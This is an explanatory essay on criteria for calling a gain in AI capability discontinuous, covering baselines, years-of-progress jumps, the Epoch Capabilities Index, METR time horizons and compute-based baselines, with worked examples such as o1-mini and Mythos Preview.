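# How to decide whether a change in AI capability is discontinuous

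## What a claim of discontinuity has to specify

Researchers who follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) plot the scores of successive models against time and extend the line. They call a result far above the extended line a discontinuity. Forecasters care about such results because they upset predictions, and AI companies care because a model much stronger than expected may need safeguards that nobody has prepared. The field has no standard test for a discontinuity, and two people looking at the same scores can disagree about whether one has occurred.

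Anthropic (2026) introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* placed the model five to seven months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own earlier models, but only one or two months ahead of the trend in the best models from all companies.

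The two figures rest on different baselines, a baseline being the expectation with which one compares a new result. Anthropic's chart contains only Claude models. It also uses Anthropic's own variant of a public index, but the variant does not explain the gap: after a conversion to the public index, the lead over the all-company trend was still only 1.6 months. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, relays an explanation from the technologist Ramez Naam, who found that Claude models had long scored well below OpenAI's and that Mythos Preview moved them narrowly ahead. If that is right, Anthropic caught up quickly while the best score available anywhere rose at about its usual pace. (The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's analysis is meaningful.)

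Disputes about discontinuity in AI progress are about whether a step was much larger than people had reason to expect, and for that people have to choose a criterion. The mathematical definition of continuity can't serve as one. A function is continuous at a moment *t* if its value stays as close as one likes to its value at *t* throughout some short enough interval around *t*. Checking this requires values at moments arbitrarily close to *t*, but a record of AI progress consists of a few dozen scores, weeks or months apart. Connecting the scores with straight lines always produces a continuous curve, while holding each record flat until the next model beats it produces a jump at every new record.

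### Jumps, accelerations and fast growth

People often use "discontinuity" for three different patterns. Suppose that a one-point gain on a test represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and that the best score has risen by 10 points a year. The table compares that earlier trend with three invented histories.

| | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
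| Earlier trend, continued | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 165 | 175 | 185 | 195 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 |
| Fast, steady growth | 100 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 220 | 250 | 280 | 310 |

A jump is a change in level. The score in year 4 is 165 rather than the 140 expected from the old line, and the best score then climbs by 10 points a year again, staying 25 points above that line. An acceleration is a change in slope. No single score in that row stands out much, but progress runs at 20 points a year from year 3 on, so the distance from the old line grows from 10 points to 20, then 30, then 40. Fast, steady growth involves neither change. Anyone who had extended the line from the first two scores would have predicted all the others, even though each yearly gain of 30 points is nearly as large as the 35-point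 gain in the year of the jump and might astonish a casual observer.

In year 4, nobody can yet tell a jump from an acceleration. After a score of 165, the next score could be 175, which would mean a jump, or 200, which would mean that progress now runs at 35 points a year. The best score could also stay at 165 until the old trend catches up with it, halfway between years 6 and 7, which would mean that one model came early and nothing else changed. In the week of a release, observers can therefore establish that a score departs from the baseline, but not which kind of departure it is.

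A prominent recent claim concerns slope alone, so it does not depend on any one model having landed far above the trend line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). METR estimated that the company now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. Outsiders can check only part of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

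### Why the difference matters

Much of the interest in these patterns comes from an older dispute about AI takeoff, the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would use each improvement to make the next. He thought this loop would either die out or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require an improbably exact balance of returns. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI. In his illustration, AI that can make the world economy grow by 50 percent a year comes before AI that can make it grow by 100 percent, probably by years rather than months. This takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. The two camps largely agree that progress would be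 very rapid once AI matched people at research, but disagree about what happens before then.

Whether a change is discontinuous affects, among other things, how much warning people get. If capability rises without jumps, weaker systems show dangerous behaviour while it is still manageable, and people can try out safety methods on them. An acceleration shortens this warning but does not eliminate it. In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reliably detected the change within two to three months. Before a jump there is no such change to detect, because the last score before it looks like any other.

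Discontinuity also matters because it affects whether trends can be extrapolated at all. If a forecaster misses an acceleration, the error grows gradually and the forecaster can refit the line as new scores come in, whereas a large jump makes the forecast badly wrong at once, possibly at the capability level where it mattered most. AI Impacts had similar motives for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies from ship size to explosives. It thought the likelihood of discontinuous progress affected which AI scenarios were plausible and which research was most useful at the time.

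The word "discontinuity" can mislead in this literature because Christiano also uses it for a sudden change in the *rate* of progress. In the table's terms, that is an abrupt acceleration, and a person can consistently expect one without expecting a jump.

### The parts of a criterion

A criterion for a discontinuity comes down to an inequality. Let *y* be the new model's score, *x* its position on the horizontal axis of the chart, *b*(*x*) the score that the baseline predicts at that position, and *θ* a threshold. The result is a discontinuity if

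*y* − *b*(*x*) > *θ*.

The inequality is not definitely true or false until the person claiming a discontinuity specifies a metric, a scale, a horizontal axis, a date for each point, a baseline and a threshold.

The metric and the scale determine *y*. The metric is what one measures, and even a narrow subject can be measured in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend, while *How good is Mythos?* pooled a different set of cybersecurity tests and found it less than one month ahead. The scale is how the numbers are spaced. If the longest task that models can complete goes from 2 hours to 4, then 8, then 16, the last step is twice as large as the one before it in hours, but the same size in doublings.

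The position *x* depends on the horizontal axis, which is usually time but can also be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Suppose the 165-point model in the table used ten times as much training compute as its 130-point predecessor, and every earlier tenfold increase had also added 35 points. Then the model is 25 points above the trend in time but exactly on the trend in compute. When the axis is time, each model needs a date, and there are several to choose from: the end of training, the first use inside the company, the announcement, and the public release. If the trend rises 10 points a year, moving the date by six months changes the predicted score by 5 points. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos Preview, which had only an announcement date at the time, with models dated by their public release. This difference in dating may account for some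 or all of Mythos Preview's lead.

The baseline supplies *b*(*x*). It can be an earlier rate of progress, a relation between compute and scores, or a forecast, and it has to specify whose models count. Suppose the jump in the table comes from a single company's models, while the best model from any company scored 150 in year 3 and the best score was also rising by 10 points a year. Extrapolating the company's own scores gives 140 for year 4, and extrapolating the best scores in the whole field gives 160. A score of 165 is therefore 25 points above the first baseline and 5 above the second. Naam's account of Mythos Preview has this structure.

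The last thing to specify is the threshold, *θ*. By the company's own baseline, its result is a discontinuity if *θ* is 20 points but not if it is 30, so someone who picks *θ* after seeing the score can get whichever verdict they want. AI Impacts set its thresholds in units of time, counting a result as a moderate discontinuity if it came ten years early and a large one if it came a hundred years early. Its researchers also judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend had been regular enough for the new point to break clearly with it. They acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, but some such check is hard to avoid, because an excess of 25 points means little if past scores scatter by 20 points around their trend line.

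### The index and the time horizon

People debating recent AI progress rely heavily on two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Analysts usually reduce the scores on either measure to a frontier series, which includes only models that beat all earlier ones. If five models come out in turn with scores of 140, 138, 145, 143 and 150, the frontier series is 140, 145, 150. This keeps small and cheap models from lowering the trend, but it also means that the series can never fall and that one erroneously high score excludes every later model until one beats it.

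Epoch AI built the ECI because a single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of capability, and models pass through that range quickly. A weak model and a hopeless one both score near zero, and a good model and an excellent one both score near 100 percent. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks covering around 200 models. They assume that each model has one capability number *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-curve, in its simplest form 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They then find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models can thus receive comparable numbers without having taken the same tests,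 provided that other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent better than one at 130. Ho and colleagues fit their trend to the models that advanced the state of the art, and found that the improvement each year was about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They concede that a single number oversimplifies, and that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better in general. Anthropic's variant, the AECI, uses a different set of benchmarks, some of them internal, and its values are not comparable with the public ones.

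METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses capability as a length of human work, called the time horizon. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert estimate where reliable timings are missing. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50 percent. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off. With *β* equal to 1, a model with a horizon of two hours would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones. The horizon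 measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone; models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50 percent on every task near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

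The frontier series here is the highest of METR's estimates for models released up to each date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Analysts therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. But equal multiples need not be equally hard steps, as Fithian (2026) argues in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The series has gaps because METR does not test every notable model. Its upper end is the least certain part, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's researchers have since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI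 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

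## Counting years of progress at the earlier rate

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as a length of time, namely the number of years that the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers choose a metric and collect its record values with their dates. For each new record they decide what the trend had been until then, and find its rate by dividing the progress between two earlier records by the years between them. They divide the new gain by this rate, which converts it into years, and subtract the time that has passed since the last record. The result is the size of the jump, *D*:

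*D* = (new − old) / rate − elapsed time

In the project's example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so *D* is 95 years.

On a straight-line trend, *D* is the new record's excess over the baseline in points, divided by the earlier yearly rate. The baseline is the last record plus what the earlier rate would have added since. *D* is also how long the old trend would take to catch up with the new record. The invented jump in the previous section's table, 35 points in one year against an earlier rate of 10 points a year, gives 35/10 − 1 = 2.5 years. A threshold of ten years is therefore an excess of ten times the yearly gain. If a metric grows by a constant percentage, the researchers make the same calculation with logarithms.

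Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, progress that follows a long enough standstill doesn't count as a discontinuity. If the record of 600 had stood for a hundred years instead of five, the 800-unit development would have arrived exactly on schedule, with a *D* of zero, even though the technology had not improved in living memory.

### Choosing the metric and the earlier rate

An invention affects many metrics, and the choice of metric can determine whether it counts as a discontinuity. AI Impacts lists eight metrics for cotton gins alone, from the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day to the number of injuries. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in the energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. Someone who tries enough metrics will nearly always find a jump in one of them, so the researchers left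 out metrics that hardly anyone cares about and metrics that someone had constructed to include a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one street during the weeks when a household there discovered a cheap shop.

Choosing the earlier rate also takes judgement. The researchers pick the stretch of history that seems to represent the current trend, rather than fitting a line through all the data, and average the progress between its first and last records. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they may measure the rate for a 1992 record from 1967 onwards. After a single fast step, they still compare the next record with the old, slower rate. After two fast steps in a row, they generally switch to the faster rate from the third record. Without a rule like this, they would count nearly every record in a period of faster progress as a discontinuity.

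The formula needs at least two earlier records, and it gives no finite answer when the earlier rate is zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts excludes such cases. An AI benchmark on which every earlier model scored zero has the same problem.

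It is also unclear what counts as one step. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, called this part of the definition "kind of vague" in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, and allowed that many small steps within ten minutes might as well count as one. The spacing of the data also matters. The project's figures for book production are 50 or 100 years apart, and several of them look like jumps of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes this as not very surprising in a noisy series with one data point per century.

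### What the project found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large (a hundred years or more). Many came from trends so sparse or irregular that nobody could have had a firm expectation of the next record. Only 20 of the 88 passed the researchers' check for a clear break with an established trend, and the project calls these robust. One invention can move several metrics, so the project also counted events. Ten events caused large robust jumps, and another five, among them the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused moderate robust ones. The ten large ones were these:

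| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
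| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

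Even a robust jump can depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The project had no long series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with Royal Navy warships and assumed that warship size grew exponentially. The growth was closer to hyperbolic, which steepens faster than any exponential. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

These counts don't measure how common jumps are in general, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. They gathered around ninety suggestions by methods that included asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. About a third of the trends they studied contained a large robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Any given record is much less likely to be such a jump. Even in this selected group,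 such jumps made up on average only 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range, and by then they were far faster than ships. AI Impacts noticed the same pattern in ballistic missiles. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump, even though there was no sign of it in the earlier records.

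The project also found that jumps and accelerations tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress after it than before.

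The formula can also miss an acceleration. Growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Yet no single car was ten years ahead of the average rate across all earlier records, because the new records followed one another so closely. Splitting the history into several straight trends instead gives four jumps of between 12 and 25 years.

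### Chess engines and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess program in each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose so evenly that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time when a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists that kept the same hardware recorded a smaller but still large rise, so the new program and the faster computer probably both contributed. An earlier AI Impacts estimate dated the jump to 2007 and put it at a bit over five years.

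The other case is AlexNet, the neural network widely credited with starting the boom in deep learning. In the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, it mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images. Every other entrant from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how one transforms the error rate. The contest had run only twice before, so the earlier trend consists of two points, which are too few to show its shape.

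Grace cautions that two AI trends are a small sample. Still, AlexNet falls well short of the project's ten-year threshold on every version of the calculation. Either AlexNet mattered for reasons other than the size of its lead, or that threshold is too coarse for AI.

### The method applied to o1-mini

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows the same calculation for a more recent model. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI gives it a score of 136.64. The previous record holder, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 20 June with a score of 130.00. The record rose by 6.64 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years.

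For the earlier rate one can go back to OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI considers the first genuinely frontier model in its standard data. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023. From there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record rose by 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year, and so

*D* = 6.64 / 3.0 − 0.23 = 2.0 years.

Epoch AI's own figure for the earlier rate is 6 points a year, which more than halves the jump, to 6.64 / 6 − 0.23 = 0.9 years. That rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to ten record-setting non-reasoning models. Five of the ten came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have used this line as a forecast in September 2024. But it shows how fast non-reasoning models kept improving, which makes it a sensible baseline for measuring what reasoning added.

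AI Impacts' rules could also justify a higher rate than either. The record rose only from 126.19 to 126.51 in the year after GPT-4, then gained the other 3.49 of the 3.81 points in less than four months of 2024. A researcher could treat those months as the current trend, as in the example of the metric that was flat until 1967. The earlier rate would then be 11.4 points a year, and o1-mini would be about four months ahead.

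The scores themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90 percent interval from 132.97 to 138.02. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval, because it is one of the index's two fixed points, and any uncertainty about it ends up in the intervals of the other models. Using the ends of o1-mini's interval in place of its central score gives the following jumps, in years:

| Earlier rate | o1-mini at 132.97 | at 136.64 | at 138.02 |
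|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points a year (average since GPT-4) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 points a year (Epoch AI's line) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 11.4 points a year (average since February 2024) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

GPT-4's interval does more damage, because the formula divides by the earlier rate. It runs from 120.78 to 130.06. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that range, the record had been rising by 7.3 points a year, and o1-mini was only 0.7 years ahead. If it was at the top, there had been no progress at all between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the formula gives no usable answer. The estimate of two years thus rests on an earlier gain of 3.81 points whose starting point is uncertain by more than 9. (Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so the extremes for different models need not occur together, and one should not combine them into a single 90 percent range for *D*.)

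AI Impacts probably would not call this jump robust. Epoch AI draws a band around its line for non-reasoning models, and the next record should fall inside that band nine times out of ten. When o1-mini was released, the band ran from about 127 to just under 138, and o1-mini was inside it, near the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been about a point below the line, so part of the gain only brought the record back up to the line. Measured from the line instead of from the last record, o1-mini was 4 points, or about eight months, ahead.

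### The ten-year threshold in a fast-moving field

o1-mini does not come near ten years on any of these versions. That is weak evidence of continuity, because hardly any conceivable model could have passed the test. At 3 points a year, a ten-year jump in September 2024 required a score of about 161. OpenAI reached that level nineteen months later, in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71. If GPT-5.5 Pro had appeared in place of o1-mini, it would have barely passed. At Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year, it would have been five years ahead and failed.

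The requirement has since become harder to meet. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini. At that rate, a ten-year jump requires a gain of more than 140 points, but Epoch AI's entire table spans only 108, from a small open model of April 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A gain of 6.64 points after 84 days counted as a two-year jump at the rate since GPT-4, but would now count as a jump of about three months.

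This shrinkage can begin with the next record. OpenAI's o1 came out 96 days after o1-mini and added 6.03 points, almost as much as o1-mini had. But o1-mini's gain now counted as earlier progress, which raised the average rate since GPT-4 from 3.0 to 7.0 points a year. As a result, *D* for o1 is 0.6 years, much lower than for o1-mini.

A relative threshold would avoid some of this. For instance, one could divide *D* by the length of the series that established the trend. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, so the superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of a trend 76 years old, a ratio of 1.8. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a naval series that began in 1637, which also gives a ratio of 1.8. For o1-mini, *D* is 2.0 years and the earlier series is 1.27 years long. The ratio is therefore 1.6, close to those of the other two, which are among the project's ten large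 robust cases. With Epoch AI's rate, o1-mini's ratio falls to 0.7.

Short series, however, easily produce high ratios. AlexNet's three to six years of progress came after a trend of only one year, from the first ImageNet contest to the second, so its ratio is between 3 and 6, higher than the superconductor's. Two data points can't establish a trend. It is therefore even more important with a relative threshold than with an absolute one to check that the earlier trend was regular, and o1-mini would probably fail that check.

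A defender of the ten-year threshold can reply that it was meant to pick out jumps with serious consequences, not unusual ones. AI Impacts doesn't derive the number ten in its account of the method, but it was interested in large jumps because of what might follow them. It connects discontinuities with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, and with a single deployment of AI that matters more than all others, and it suggests that both arguably require a large jump. Governments and rival companies need time to respond, and they don't respond faster because a benchmark is rising faster. On this view, a jump worth a few months gives nobody a lasting lead, and if no AI model ever passes the ten-year test, that is reassuring about AI rather than evidence that the test is flawed.

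A threshold should depend on what one fears, as the reply says, but that doesn't justify setting it at ten years of progress. The consequences of a jump depend on how much more capable the new system is, and a year of progress adds more capability when the field is moving fast. METR originally reported that its time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings. A single release would have to raise the horizon from two hours to roughly 145 years of full-time human work to meet the threshold, and a far smaller jump could give one company a dangerous lead.

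Years of progress at the earlier rate also differ from years of actual lead. By the GPT-4 average, o1-mini was two years ahead, but the Chinese company DeepSeek passed its score with DeepSeek-R1 four months later, in January 2025. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend, but according to AI Impacts, someone apparently built a larger ship after about 40 years. In both cases, progress after the jump was much faster than the earlier rate. Someone worried about a decisive advantage needs to know how soon others will catch up, and *D* gives that time only if the old rate continues.

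A threshold chosen for its consequences would probably be measured in months. A company that needs three months to prepare safeguards for a much stronger model should worry about any jump worth more than three months of progress, which at 14 points a year is 3.5 points on the index. A gap that small is hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 158.95 to 164.88, about 3 points on either side of its score.

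## Measuring departure from what training compute predicts

The years-of-progress measure, *D*, does not depend on what caused a gain. A company that improves its model by spending ten times as much on training gets the same *D* as one that achieves the same improvement through a better method with no extra spending. To separate the two cases, researchers can plot capability against the logarithm of training compute instead of the date, fit a line, and call a result discontinuous if it lies far above that line.

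They use the logarithm of compute because multiplying compute by a given factor adds roughly the same amount to capability each time. Going from 10^24 operations to 10^25 raises capability about as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second step uses ten times as much compute. Ho and colleagues found approximately this pattern on the scale behind the ECI.

### Splitting a gain into parts

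Their equation for a model's capability *C* is

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is the slope of the line, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms have improved together over the years, so a single regression across all models cannot easily tell their effects apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. With that slope, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The field calls this fall algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it.

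The baseline has to let *b* rise, because a line fitted to old models soon becomes useless. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Nearly every current model would count as a discontinuity if measured against a line from GPT-3's time.

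If *g* is the expected yearly rise in *b*, the gain from an old model to a new one Δ*t* years later splits into three parts:

*C*₂ − *C*₁ = *k* log(*F*₂/*F*₁) + *g*Δ*t* + *r*

Here *k* log(*F*₂/*F*₁) is the gain from more compute, *g*Δ*t* is the gain from expected algorithmic progress, and *r* is the residual gain. The change in capability is discontinuous if *r* exceeds the threshold.

This example is invented, but its rates are realistic. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale of Ho and colleagues and 20 points above it on the ECI, so their estimates convert to about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute and 7 for each year of algorithmic progress. Suppose a company's last model scored 150, and six months later the company releases a model that used five times as much compute and scores 165.

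| Part of the 15-point gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 9 × log₁₀ 5 | 6.3 |
| Expected algorithmic progress | 7 × 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Unexplained remainder | 15 − 6.3 − 3.5 | 5.2 |

If the best score normally rises by 14 points a year, the new model is 8 points ahead of the calendar trend but only about 5.2 points ahead of the compute baseline. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the company would have needed 3.8 times as much compute to reach 165 without that unexplained 5.2-point improvement. Researchers call this factor a compute-equivalent gain.

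The slope is uncertain, at 0.20 for Llama 2 but only 0.12 for Llama 3.1. This matters little in this example because a lower slope predicts less gain from compute but attributes more of the past progress to algorithms, so the errors partly cancel. The remainder is 4.2 points with the Llama 2 estimates and 5.6 with the Llama 3.1 estimates. The errors no longer cancel when compute rises much faster than usual. If the company had used a hundred times as much compute, the expected gain would be 25 points with one set of estimates and 18 with the other. The compute baseline is therefore least certain for unusually large training runs, which is when people most want one.

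### Where the calendar and the compute line disagree

With the central estimates, a hundredfold increase in compute over six months should add about 21.5 points, which is 14.5 points above the calendar trend but on the compute line. The distinction affects what to expect next because the company cannot keep raising compute at that rate. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an unusually large increase in compute as bringing future capabilities into the present.

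The opposite happens when a better method arrives while spending is flat. The method makes up for the missing compute, so the best score stays on its calendar trend while the model lies well above the compute line. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. Expected algorithmic progress accounts for about 0.13 of that and compute accounts for none, which leaves at least 0.43 units, equivalent to roughly a thirteenfold increase in compute. GPT-5 was still close to the calendar trend. It scored 0.14 units higher than the previous best model, OpenAI's o3 from April, and at the usual rate the record should have risen by about 0.17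 over that period.

The new method was reasoning training. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

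Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reached the tenfold figure by estimating how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Some of the gain comes from compute that a reasoning model uses while answering, which pre-training compute does not include.

### How well compute predicts results

Training loss is the measure that compute predicts best. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and for a fixed recipe it follows a curve of the form *L* = *L*₀ + *aF*^(−*α*), where *F* is training compute and *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent *α* of 0.093 for small language models, so a tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the removable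 loss. In the best-known success, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

A model's loss doesn't reliably predict its benchmark scores, because post-training changes the scores and some abilities seem to appear suddenly with scale. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used thousands of model versions to estimate a ceiling for each of six benchmarks, meaning the score that only the best models with a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. They fitted these ceilings to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising,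 so using the old one as a baseline would have meant counting ordinary progress as a series of departures. Even a stable ceiling gives only a limit, since a model can score well below it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6 times a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes much of the improvement. An older statistical study of 231 language models found about 3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver* is higher, at 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, because it is meant to include post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60.

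Each figure would change the verdict on the invented 165-point model:

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Expected gain in six months | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 0.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Older statistical study | 3 times | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 5.4 | 3.3 |
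| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 8.0 | 0.7 |

Not all of these rates suit a baseline for the best models. MIRI's estimate tracks the models that reach an existing capability level with the least compute. Their developers can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This reduces the compute needed to match an existing level without taking anyone beyond it. For a record-setting model, the rates between 3 and 10 seem more relevant, and these still leave the remainder anywhere from about 4 to 7 points.

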